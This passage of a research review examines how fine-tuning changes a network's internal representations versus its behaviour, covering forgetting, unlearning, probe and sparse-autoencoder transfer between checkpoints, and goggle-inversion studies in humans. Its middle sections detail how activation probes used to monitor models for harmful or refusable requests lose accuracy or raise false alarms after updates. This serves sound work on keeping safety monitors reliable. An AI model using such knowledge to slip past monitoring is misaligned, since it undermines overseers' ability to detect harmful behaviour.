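Early evidence came from small transformers trained on artificial tasks. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained networks to count letters in a string, mostly *a*, and then fine-tuned them to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* always occurred exactly once more than *a*, so a network could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a wrapper.

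Networks that had rarely counted *b* before seemed to have learned such a wrapper, since they did well only on strings where the fixed difference held. Jain and colleagues then looked for neurons whose removal helped a network count *a* again. Removing 5 to 15 of them was enough, and made the network worse at counting *b*. A probe could still read the number of *a*'s from the network's activity. The results were clearest when fine-tuning used a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate. At a tenth, the probe became less accurate in networks with little practice at counting *b*.

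Further training also restored the ability to count *a*. Networks that had already practised counting *b* in pretraining relearned to count *a* in 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that best fit the wrapper account took about 3,000 steps, which was only modestly faster than a control network that had started out counting *b*. The control took 4,500 steps to learn to count *a*, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate.

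Jain and colleagues repeated the test with small language models that wrote children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to avoid plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. After one kind of fine-tuning, 12% of the stories had a twist, the same as for a control model that had never trained on twists. After 30 steps of retraining, 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories had a twist, compared with 31% of the control's, and after 3,000 steps the two rates were about equal. Nearly all the percentages in this test are multiples of a sixteenth, so they probably come from very few stories. The other kinds of fine-tuning had left twists in 31% to 69% of stories, so the quick return of twists in those models is weaker evidence that the representation remained.

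### Deleted rules that a network can still interpret

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured how long an unused ability lasts. They trained a transformer on an artificial grammar, so they knew the structure behind every sequence. Each sequence starts as one hidden symbol. Rules replace it with a pair of symbols, then replace each of those with another pair, until four levels of replacement produce 16 visible tokens. In the main experiment, each of 24 symbols could be replaced by any of six pairs, called synonyms. No pair belonged to two symbols, so anyone who knew the rules could work back from the tokens to the hidden symbols.

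Luo and colleagues trained the network for a million steps, then deleted three of the six pairs that each symbol could become at every level, and fine-tuned the network on sequences that used only the remaining pairs. For example, if the symbol *A* could become *cd* or *ef*, they might delete *ef*. The network should then stop producing *ef* for *A*, but nothing in the new data contradicts the old rule that *ef* stands for *A*.

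They used separate probes for what the network produced and what it represented. For the generation probe, they let the network write sequences, traced these back through the original grammar and counted how often it had used a deleted rule. For the representation probe, they took a sequence *x*, replaced one pair with a deleted synonym to get *x*′, and compared the network's activity at the second-to-last token, from which it predicts the last one. The score is

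*q* = (1/*d*) E[*ĥ*(*x*) · *ĥ*(*x*′)],

where *ĥ* is the standardised activity of the *d* units after the last normalisation layer, and E is the average over sequences. If *q* is near 1, the network treats the deleted pair and its synonym alike. As a baseline, the researchers also measured the score after replacing the hidden symbol with a different one.

The share of deleted rules in the network's output soon fell from a half to almost zero. But *q* stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training. Until then, the network still used the deleted rules when they appeared in its input. If the context contained deleted pairs but the next token followed from the remaining rules, its predictions stayed close to the best possible. When Luo and colleagues gave it the first half of a sequence with some deleted pairs, it usually wrote a second half that fitted the first,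 using only the remaining rules. Much later in training, the second half often didn't fit.

The score *q* compares two inputs within the same network, so it could stay at 1 even if fine-tuning had changed both representations together. A linear probe has the same limitation, because the researchers refitted it at each stage on the remaining rules before testing it on the deleted ones. Both measures show that the network still treated synonyms as equivalent, but not that its activity was the same as before fine-tuning.

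### Why production and interpretation change at different speeds

Training on the new data steadily pushes the network away from producing deleted rules, but nothing in the data protects or damages its ability to interpret those rules. Luo and colleagues propose that this ability disappears through the noise-driven drift described in the theory section.

The learning rate *η* should have a different effect under each of the two causes. Adam, the training method, keeps the size of each update at about *η*. If *t* updates all push a weight in the same direction, it moves by about *ηt*. If their directions are random, they partly cancel, and the weight moves by about *η*√*t*. The number of steps needed to move a weight a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/*η* under a steady push and 1/*η*² under noise. With the learning rate tripled, the network should stop producing deleted rules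 in a third as many steps and lose the ability to interpret them in a ninth as many.

Training at three learning rates, from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴, confirmed both predictions. A lower learning rate therefore lengthens the period in which the network's outputs have changed but its representation has not, and it lengthens this period by a larger factor than the time the outputs take to change. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that old abilities survived better at a low learning rate.

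In another test, Luo and colleagues removed most of the steady push by changing the training objective to ignore any token to which the network already assigned a very low probability. The network then stopped suppressing the deleted rules further, but *q* fell on the same schedule as before. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the fall, and strong weight decay made it happen sooner. Here, drift eventually destroys an ability because training on the new data no longer corrects errors in it.

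The network stopped producing the lowest-level rules first and the highest-level rules last. If each symbol keeps *k* pairs, the time for level *ℓ* is proportional to *k*^(*ℓ*/2), so with three pairs each level takes about 1.7 times as long as the one below. Luo and colleagues derived the same factor from a simple model in which the features are fixed and only a linear readout learns. But when they trained a linear approximation of the real network, it had the right timing only at the lowest level and was too slow at the others. Even the fast change in behaviour evidently requires some change in the network's features.

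Luo and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to an input shift than deleting rules, which never gives the network an input it can't interpret. They kept the rules at three of the four levels and randomly redrew those at the remaining level. The network's performance first fell to about what was possible without the redrawn level or any level above it, then recovered one level at a time. Recovery took longest when they had redrawn the lowest rules, which produce the visible tokens. The network may have reused its old knowledge of the higher levels, but it could have done so only after relearning the lower ones.

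**English and French.** Luo and colleagues also trained a 34-million-parameter language model on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It had almost stopped producing French well before 100 steps. To test whether it still represented French, they compared its activity on normal sentences and on the same sentences with their tokens shuffled. The two should be similar if a model can no longer process the language. For French, they became clearly more similar only after about 100 steps. The model's predictions of English following a French passage also got worse later than its predictions of French.

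English and Turkish gave similar results. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two larger code-writing models to drop certain formatting styles, the separation appeared only in some cases. The bilingual experiments used a single learning rate for fine-tuning, so they support the order of the two changes but don't test whether noise causes the later one.

### The text stays the same but the answer changes

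Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant in several stages, usually beginning with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked whether post-training changes what a model represents about a text or how the model uses that representation to answer a question. In the main test, models judged whether German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries were written by a person or an AI. The study covered six open base models and their post-trained versions, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus families.

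Laubrock measured performance by sensitivity, which is 0 at chance and negative if a model rates human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Probes on the models' activity had a median sensitivity of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. The sensitivity of the models' own answers was often close to or below 0, and post-training lowered it by a further 0.34 on average.

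To compare the representations, Laubrock fitted probes to one version of each model and tested them on the other. At the tokens of the text, sensitivity fell by at most 0.15 on average in any layer. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, it fell by between 0.7 and 1.9 on average in the upper third of the layers. Many of the probes on the text were at their maximum score, which could have hidden a change. But the drop was also small for the chats, where the probes scored below the maximum.

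Laubrock then patched activity between the base and fine-tuned versions of two models. The table shows the sensitivity of the models' answers for textbook summaries. The patches were at layer 16 of 32, but the ranges for OLMo 2 cover twelve layers.

| Model receiving the patch | No patch | Patch at the text | Patch after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| Apertus, fine-tuned | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |
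| OLMo 2, base | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.05 | −0.61 |
| OLMo 2, fine-tuned | −0.50 | −0.61 to −0.44 | 0.04 |

Patching the text made little difference. Patching the question and the answer cue that follows it transferred almost all the effect of fine-tuning, and sometimes produced a larger effect than fine-tuning itself, so a patched model can behave unlike either of its source models.

In these cases, fine-tuning mainly changed how the later tokens used the text. This change in the readout extended beyond the last layers. When Laubrock joined the first 8 layers of the fine-tuned Apertus to the other 24 layers of the base model, sensitivity fell from 0.43 to −0.50. Fine-tuning also changed the text representation in Apertus. Patching the text alone in layers 2 to 12 transferred 22% to 46% of the difference to the base model, but patching it from layer 14 onwards had no effect.

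A stronger exception came from judging whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. Fine-tuning improved the answers from 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to the maximum of 4.54 in Apertus. In OLMo 2, it also changed how the model represented negated statements. Probes at the end of the prompt couldn't detect this change because they had been perfect from the start, but patching the statement's own tokens at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement to the base version. The patch still transferred 75% when the question came after the statement and so couldn't have affected how the model processed the statement. In Apertus and two Gemma models, the same kind of patch transferred at most 19% to 45%.

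Laubrock also tested whether training labels could change a model's answers without changing how it represents the text. Adding 1,994 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 raised its sensitivity on the newspaper segments to 2.18, compared with −0.06 when the labels were random. On the chats, the correct news labels lowered its sensitivity to −0.58. Probes on the text transferred with almost no loss.

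A probe fitted to the base model to detect AI-written news explains the failure on the chats. The probe ranked the chats in the wrong order, and its scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, compared with 0.04 for the models trained on random labels. Fine-tuning had apparently linked the answer to something the base model already represented, and this link led to wrong answers on a different kind of text.

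### Is the old knowledge hidden or lost?

Research on continual learning, which trains one network on a series of tasks, has produced similar results. Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, divided the classes of CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and trained ResNet-18 on them in turn. The network's accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% after training on that task to zero after training on the last. Meanwhile, the accuracy of a newly trained probe on the last block of layers fell only from 61.6% to 46.8%. When they froze the network and trained a new last layer on the first task, accuracy recovered to 41.5%.

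They conclude that the network had mostly lost access to its knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Fresh probes succeeded even though the representation had changed a great deal. The main directions of variation in its activity had turned by 79° on average. Probes on the first two blocks improved slightly during the later tasks, to accuracies of 0.67 and 0.66, which were higher than the network itself had ever reached on the first task.

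*Lost or Hidden?* (Filus, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) looked for individual features instead. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a network's activity after one task, trained the network on further tasks, and then fitted a linear map from its new activity to the old. Many features that seemed to have vanished reappeared after the mapping. A probe fitted before the later training also regained most of its accuracy, though it recovered fully only when the network was trained with Learning without Forgetting, a method that trains the network to preserve its earlier outputs.

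No feature met Filus and colleagues' criterion for being completely lost, but the criterion was very strict. A feature that the map failed to recover still counted as lost only if a classifier trained to predict it scored exactly zero. Also, because they fitted the map on data from the old task, it may have rebuilt old features from ones the network learned later.

**The baseline objection.** Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, argue that such results overstate what a network remembers. A fresh probe can do fairly well on a task before the network has trained on it, because other tasks have already taught the network useful features. They therefore divide the accuracy lost after a task by the accuracy gained while learning it:

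relative forgetting = (*r*_after − *r*_later) / (*r*_after − *r*_before).

For example, suppose probe accuracy is 0.70 before the network learns a task, 0.85 just after, and 0.72 once it has learned other tasks. The drop of 0.13 is small, but it is 87% of the 0.15 gained from learning the task.

Hess and colleagues trained a network on 19 tasks of five image classes each. Its representation soon lost nearly everything it had gained from each task except the first few, much as its outputs did. Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, repeated the test on CIFAR-100 and saw probe accuracy for the fifth task quickly fall back to what it had been before the network learned that task.

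The first tasks looked like an exception, so Hess and colleagues also trained networks that skipped one task. Just after the first task, probe accuracy on that task was 0.234 higher in the network that had learned it than in the one that had skipped it. By the end of the series, the difference was 0.001. Whatever seemed to have survived from the first task was also learned from the later tasks.

This objection weakens the result of Trivedi and Melwani, who tested forgetting only on the first task and had neither control. If a probe on the untrained network had scored 0.40, for instance, the fall from 0.616 to 0.468 would mean the network had lost 69% of its gain over the untrained network. A network never trained on the first task might also have reached 0.468.

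The lost features can also matter for other tasks. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after each task and trained a probe on the activity of all the copies together. Excluding the first task, this improved accuracy on an unseen task by 27.4%, compared with 9.3% for the single network trained on all the tasks in sequence.

The experiment with deleted grammar rules largely avoids the objection. Luo and colleagues assigned pairs to symbols at random, so later training on the remaining rules couldn't teach the network what a deleted pair stood for. Their baseline also shows how low *q* would be if the network treated a deleted pair as a different symbol. The objection applies more to the authorship probes, because simple classifiers based on word frequencies did as well as or better than the probes on the models' activity. Authorship information would therefore probably survive almost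 any training. Patching is better evidence than the probes in that study.

### Rapid relearning as evidence

A network that relearns an old task faster than a new network learns it may have retained some of what it originally learned. Unlike a probe, a relearning test lets every layer change, so it can reveal knowledge that isn't readable from one layer. But relearning speed also depends on other factors.

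Relearning time depends partly on how strongly the network has suppressed the old behaviour. Luo and colleagues took networks from different stages of fine-tuning and trained them again on the full grammar. Networks with more fine-tuning took longer to relearn the deleted rules, and this slowdown began while probes could still read those rules almost perfectly. A network had to undo the suppression before it could produce the rules again. At the lowest level, relearning took longer than learning from scratch, so slow relearning doesn't prove that the representation was gone.

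At the three higher levels, networks whose representation was still intact relearned the rules much faster than new networks did. After long fine-tuning had destroyed the representation, only networks at the highest level kept this advantage. These results come from one random seed.

Knowledge shared between tasks can also speed up relearning. In the bilingual experiment, a model recovered its French almost immediately after 100 steps of English fine-tuning. After 1,000 steps or more, it took nearly as long to relearn French as a model trained only on English took to learn it. But the English-only model needed less data to learn French than an untrained model did, presumably because the two languages have much in common. Comparing the fine-tuned model with an untrained one would therefore have suggested that some French remained, even when most of the advantage came from English.

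A fairer control is a network trained on everything except the knowledge in question, as in the skipped-task tests by Hess and colleagues. It should be trained for as long as the network being tested, because networks can lose plasticity during training. Both networks should then use the same learning rate when they are trained on that knowledge.

Research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained network, uses controls of this kind. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) compared image classifiers that had supposedly unlearned one class with ten networks trained from scratch without that class. One method, SCRUB, reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero and kept it at 99.0% on the others. But on images of the forgotten class, the SCRUB classifier's representation had a CKA of only 0.517 with those of the ten networks, compared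 with 0.580 for the original classifier and 0.800 for another network trained without the class.

A low CKA can result from damage to the network as well as from old knowledge that remains. Another unlearning method, UNSIR, scored 0.017, but it had evidently damaged the network, because accuracy on the other classes had fallen to 27.6%. Yong and colleagues therefore also trained the unlearned networks on a few images of the forgotten class and counted the epochs until accuracy returned to 90%. They report that networks whose representations still differed from those of the retrained ones could recover the class faster.

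## Comparisons of checkpoints: representations that move while behaviour holds

A model's internal activity may change even when its answers don't, and a tool fitted to the old activity may then stop working. To look for this, researchers fit a probe or a feature dictionary to one checkpoint (a saved version of a model) and apply it to a later one. Most of these comparisons follow a change of training data, such as the move from web text to conversations, rather than a shift in inputs alone. They show how far further training moves a representation, but give only indirect evidence of what happens when a model recovers from altered inputs.

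### Old probes on new models

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, which had learned only to continue text, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model. The other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with R1, its larger reasoning model.

The probes had to separate harmful from harmless requests in XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which both kinds contain the same alarming words. For example, one prompt asks how to kill a Python process and another how to kill a person. Each score in the table is an AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. The turn is how much the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one changes.

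| Base model | AUC on base | AUC on distilled model | Turn | AUC on chat model | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 35° | 0.872 | 34° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35° | 0.925 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31° | 0.926 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 31° | 0.938 | 17° |

The size of the turn didn't predict the change in AUC. A turn of about 30° also seems to be normal for these distilled models. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How", and these directions turned by similar amounts.

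The stable AUCs hide an increase in false alarms. On a second set of prompts, OR-Bench, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous when applied to the base models, and 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled ones. AUC depends only on how the prompts rank, so it doesn't change if all the scores rise together. Anyone who reused these probes with their old thresholds would get more false alarms.

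Some of what transferred may also be information about wording, which every version of a model has to represent. On OR-Bench, a classifier given only the prompt text reached an AUC of 0.640, compared with 0.669 to 0.840 for the probes on the base models.

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) found less consistent transfer in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*. They gave base models a neutral sentence about a country, an occupation, a political figure or an invented name, then trained probes on the resulting activity to predict the models' answers to questions such as what share of an occupation's members are women. When applied to the instruction-tuned versions, many of these probes predicted the tuned models' answers about as well as probes trained on those models.

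The old probes did worse on political figures and invented names, though in many of these cases the tuned model's own probes did badly too. The target was the tuned model's answer rather than a fixed label, so a poor result could mean either that tuning moved the representation or that it changed the answer.

### How a probe can survive a rotation

A linear probe computes a score *w* · *x* + *b* from the activity *x*, so the score changes only when *x* moves along the direction *w*. Suppose a model represents each prompt with three numbers, and the average harmful prompt differs from the average harmless one by (2, 1, 0). The second number varies a lot within each class, so the trained probe gives it no weight and uses only the first.

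Further training then changes the difference to (2, 0, 1). This turns the direction between the classes by 37°, since the cosine of the angle is 4/5. But the first number still differs by 2 between the classes, so the probe works as well as before if that number varies within each class as much as it did.

Even a turn directly away from the probe costs less than one might expect. If the two classes form round clouds of equal spread, and *d* is the distance between their centres in units of that spread, then

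AUC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A turn of *θ* multiplies the distance that the probe sees by cos *θ*. An AUC of 0.93 would fall to only 0.90 after a turn of 30°, and to 0.77 after 60°.

On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe could find, more than the 82% to 86% that cos *θ* predicts. Part of the turn therefore seems to lie in directions that don't affect the probes' output. The evidence for this pattern comes from four base models, and the chat models didn't show it consistently.

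### Probes that failed within 1,500 steps

Probes stopped working much faster in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026). As a model continued training, probes fitted to it earlier fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 steps for all three random seeds. Probes also failed in all six tests that applied them to a copy of the model trained from another seed.

The new network still contained the information the old probes needed. Dingeto recorded the activity of both networks on about 7,000 matched inputs and, without using labels, fitted an affine map, *Ah* + *c*, that estimates the old activity from the new activity *h*. The old probes regained their original performance in all nine cases when applied to the mapped activity.

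Such a repair can't supply information that the new activity lacks, because

*w* · (*Ah* + *c*) + *b* = (*A*ᵀ*w*) · *h* + (*w* · *c* + *b*).

The right-hand side is itself a linear probe on the new activity, so fitting the map in effect retrains the old probe, using matched pairs of activity instead of labels.

Dingeto also restricted the map to find out what kind of change had made the probes fail. A pure rotation recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Maps of rank 1 or 4 recovered almost none, and recovering nearly all of it required a non-orthogonal change of rank 16 to 64, which alters lengths and angles along that many independent directions. CKA and the Procrustes distance ignore rotation, so they would miss much of the change that made the probes fail.

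However, this breakdown comes from only three pairs of networks. Two pairs differ in random seed, and only one consists of an earlier and a later checkpoint of the same model, so the figures may not hold for ordinary updates. There is more evidence that affine maps are useful in general. Chen, Merullo and colleagues used them to transfer probes between language models of different sizes in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025).

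### Why do some probes last longer?

The results in Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) fall between these extremes and help separate the possible causes. Duan trained probes on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, froze the probes, and then updated the models. The updates included quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits; LoRA, which trains small added modules and leaves the original weights unchanged; and QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model.

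| Update | Median change in AUC | Tests where AUC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1% to 3% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% |

How often probes got worse varied with the concept they detected. Across all the updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests of probes for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests that a model should refuse. Duan trained the refusal probes on XSTest, the same prompts that Tsatsos used, so the choice of concept may explain much of the difference between the two studies.

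The AUC scale exaggerates this spread. By the formula above, a turn of 30° lowers the refusal probes' median AUC of 0.993 by 0.01 and the personal-information probes' median AUC of 0.848 by 0.035. The actual median drop for personal information was 0.089, so the scale doesn't explain the whole spread. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may have disturbed the activity that those probes read.

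Refusal does not always transfer so well. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that post-training changes the direction that controls refusal, and that the base model's direction has limited effect in the post-trained model. The test added the direction to the model's activations to change its behaviour, while Duan's probe only had to distinguish two kinds of prompt. Duan also started from models that had already learned to refuse.

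The amount of training can't fully explain the harm to the probes, since distillation on 800,000 samples is a heavier intervention than LoRA but did less harm. How the training changes the activity matters more directly. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also examined models trained from the same four bases by reinforcement learning alone. Their activity had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models, so the activity that a probe reads had barely changed.

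How far training has progressed may also matter. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) found that during pretraining, the directions of features keep drifting after they have taken on a recognisable meaning, and stabilise only late. Dingeto probed models that were still training. Some were very small transformers trained on artificial stories, where a whole run could last 3,000 steps, so another 1,500 would be a large share of their training.

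The ranking of the studies is consistent with probes lasting longer in larger models. Dingeto trained models with at most 160 million parameters, Duan's models had 2 and 7 billion, and Tsatsos's had 7 to 32 billion. But the studies also differ in the concept probed, the training and the probe's location in the model, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

Tsatsos and Duan measured activity at different token positions. Tsatsos averaged it over the last eight tokens of the plain prompt, while Duan used the last token of a prompt in chat format. That token is close to where the model begins its answer and where Laubrock found that fine-tuning had its largest effects. In a smaller test, the AUC of Duan's probes fell by 0.082 when they were applied to the model's response and by 0.030 when they were applied to the prompt. A probe applied to the text of a request may therefore stay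 accurate longer than one applied where the model prepares its answer.

### Reusing feature dictionaries

Large sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, so researchers often reuse one made for a base model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trains a dictionary of 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's base model and applies it to later versions that had learned to hold conversations.

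A dictionary trained on a base model usually also works on the chat version, according to earlier tests that Tsatsos reviews. When researchers replaced the activity in the chat version of Mistral 7B with a dictionary's reconstruction of it, the model kept 98.85% of its predictive performance with the base model's dictionary and 99.01% with one trained on the chat model itself. The base model's dictionary reconstructed activity poorly in the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during chat training.

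*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) gives a similar comparison for Gemma 2 2B. Replacing activations with the base dictionary's reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model. The dictionary evidently fit both models about equally well, but both increases are large, so it captured neither model very closely.

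*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) followed models through repeated generations of training on model-written text. Dictionaries learned before this training fitted each successive generation less well, and the drift was greatest in the deeper layers.

Training the old dictionary further removed most of its reconstruction error. In Pythia, however, probes limited to a few of the dictionary's features still did worse than before, while probes that could use all of them did not. The information was still present, but it was no longer concentrated in the same few features. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct a new model's activity well even when the old labels for its features have become unreliable.

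### What chat training shares, alters and adds

Crosscoders fit one dictionary to both the base and chat models, so they can sort features into those that chat training kept, changed or introduced. Using a crosscoder with the BatchTopK rule on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues classified 62,373 of 73,728 features as shared, 134 as specific to the chat model and 5 as specific to the base model. About 15% belonged to none of these groups. A standard crosscoder had classified 3,176 features as chat-specific, but the Latent Scaling test flagged 67% of them as misclassified.

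A feature counts as shared if its direction has a similar length in both models. For 39% of the shared features, the two directions differed by about 26° or more, so many features that existed both before and after chat training had moved. Features can also change in when they are active. The standard crosscoder listed 109 pairs of features as separate, one in each model, even though their directions were nearly the same. In 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mostly on different text, which suggests that the models represented some concepts in the same way but used them in different contexts.

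The new features were clearly related to conversation. One responded to false statements by a user, another to questions about the model's own feelings, and several to different reasons for refusing a request. About 40% were active mainly on the tokens that mark where a user's or model's turn begins and ends.

Minder and colleagues tested whether the features affected predictions by adding their contributions to the base model's activity, then running the remaining layers of the chat model. They selected the 3,176 features most specific to the chat model. Adding the more specific half of these removed 50% of the difference in predictions near the start of a reply, compared with 6% for the other half. Over whole replies, the activity that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as all the features in its dictionary.

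The dictionary therefore gives an incomplete list of what chat training changed. It also can't distinguish newly learned features from old ones that have become active in new situations. The same method found no new features in a version of Gemma fine-tuned on medical text, or in a reasoning model after further reinforcement learning.

Such a result may reflect the tool's bias towards shared features. Kassem and colleagues tested ten models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as a set of false facts. Their modified crosscoder found features that controlled the new behaviour, while existing crosscoders found none with a comparable effect. Evidently, a small change in the representation can greatly change a model's behaviour.

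### Did behaviour really stay the same?

Few of these studies show that behaviour stayed the same while the representation changed. Tsatsos did not measure behaviour, and both distillation and chat training are meant to change it. Shrivastava and Holtzman tested tuned models that refuse questions their base versions answer. Dingeto does not report how well the models performed over the 1,500 steps in which the probes failed.

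Duan did not check the models' outputs either. Quantization is the closest to a test in which behaviour stays constant, because it is meant to preserve what a model does, and it hardly affected the probes. The updates that made the probes outdated were fine-tuning runs, which aim to change behaviour. These results show that a probe can become outdated, but not that this happens while the model's behaviour stays the same.

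In a different experiment, Dingeto measured performance after training a model with an objective that pushed its activity towards what could be rebuilt from a written description of it. The model predicted text as well as before, but even newly trained probes read details of the stories, such as their settings, less accurately. So a network can lose readable information from a layer without a measurable loss in performance. However, this objective acted directly on the activity, unlike ordinary training. For ordinary training, the clearest evidence still comes from the small networks in the theory section, whose representations drifted while their outputs stayed the same.

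### Checking a probe after an update

Anyone who monitors a model with a probe should retest the probe after each update, especially after fine-tuning. The test should measure both the AUC and the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use. Measuring how far the probed direction has turned cannot replace this test, because the turn predicted performance poorly in the comparisons by Tsatsos.

Duan trained a program to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available beforehand, such as the type of update and the probe's original accuracy. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, even for types of update it had not seen. This is good enough to decide which probes to test first when there are too many to test at once, but not to replace the tests.

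Information can remain in a model's representations after a frozen probe fails. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Realignment, which fits a map between the old and new representations without using labels, also worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and the maps brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs made the probes worse, so the repair depended on correct pairing. Realignment also requires access to the old model, which is a reason to keep a copy.

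If a fresh probe also fails, the information may have become unreadable, at least to a linear probe at that layer. Dingeto produced such a case by training a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to keep certain words easy to read from its activity, then fine-tuning it without that objective. Within 2,000 steps, the AUC of fresh probes for those words fell from 0.98–0.99 to 0.79–0.81, only slightly above that for a model never trained with the objective.

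## Human and animal evidence on adaptation to altered vision

After about a week in inverting goggles, people can walk, reach and write again. It is much harder to establish whether they also see the world upright. For decades the main evidence was the wearers' own reports, and several of the wearers were the researchers running the experiments.

### Stratton's eight days

The American psychologist George Stratton published preliminary experiments in 1896 and a longer experiment in 1897. In the longer experiment, he wore a short tube of lenses that rotated his view by 180°, swapping left and right as well as top and bottom. The tube gave him a narrow view through one eye, and he wore it for a total of 87 hours, according to *The world is upside down*, a history of goggle research by Sachse, Beermann and colleagues (2017).

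Stratton (1897), in *Vision without inversion of the retinal image*, reported that by the seventh day his hands rarely moved in the wrong direction but often went too far or not far enough. He still had two competing senses of where his body was. Once, he moved a hot iron towards the place where his left hand would have appeared with normal vision. He felt the hand shrink from the heat, although the iron was several feet away and moving further off. When he brought the hand into view, the feeling stopped.

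The new arrangement was strongest when he was active. When he walked with his hands and feet in view, the old sense of his body almost disappeared. When he sat still, it often came back, especially for his head and shoulders, which he could never see directly.

He describes a scene that looked upright at some times and not at others, depending on whether his new or old sense of his body's position was stronger. While he felt his body in its new position, everything was "right side up", but when the old position came back to mind, he seemed to be looking at the scene "from an inverted body".

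Stratton explained this through links between touch and sight. Suppose that touching an object in one place normally goes with seeing it at position *m*, and touching it in another place goes with seeing it at *n*. The lenses swap the two positions, but for some time the wearer still expects *m* from the first touch. Sight and touch agree again only when the wearer expects *n* instead. According to Stratton, the touch sensations never moved but "simply got a new visual translation". He argued that a whole visual scene can be upright or inverted only in relation to touch and movement. By "upright vision" he therefore meant agreement between the senses, which doesn't require the brain to turn the image over.

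When he took the lenses off, the scene looked bewildering for several hours, but he hardly felt that it was upside down. He turned the wrong way to avoid a chair, hesitated over which hand to use for a door handle, and stepped up nearly a foot before he reached the stairs. The room also seemed to swing when he moved his head, and traces of this lasted into the next day.

### The Innsbruck goggles

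Theodor Erismann and his student Ivo Kohler ran the best-known later experiments at the University of Innsbruck. One of their devices, from 1947, used a metal mirror to swap top and bottom without swapping left and right. Sachse and colleagues, following Kohler's writings, describe three phases:

- For the first three days, the world looked upside down. Wearers held cups the wrong way up to be filled and tried to step over ceiling lamps.
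- By the fifth day, objects that had looked upside down could suddenly look upright when the wearers traced them with their hands.
- From the sixth day, wearers saw the world upright all the time and behaved correctly.

When participants took the goggles off, the world looked upside down for a few minutes. We would expect this aftereffect if the brain had learned to turn the image over, and it differs from what Stratton described. Some participants cycled or skied in their goggles, and Kohler wore a reversing pair for 124 days, from November 1946 to March 1947.

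A 1961 review by Kottenhoff, who also worked on the Innsbruck experiments, describes less clear-cut results from five people who wore the mirrors for between five days and two weeks. From around the third day, the same object could look upright at one moment and upside down at another, depending on the context and on how strongly the view seemed to violate gravity. The wearers may have been interpreting an inverted image using what they knew about the world.

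Kohler distinguished between behaviour and perception. Gilinsky (1981), in *Reorganization of perception*, quotes his account of goggles that swap left and right. Walking and reaching became almost faultless after two or three weeks, while the view still looked reversed. Kohler wrote that "correct seeing" always came, but later.

### Testing perception as well as asking about it

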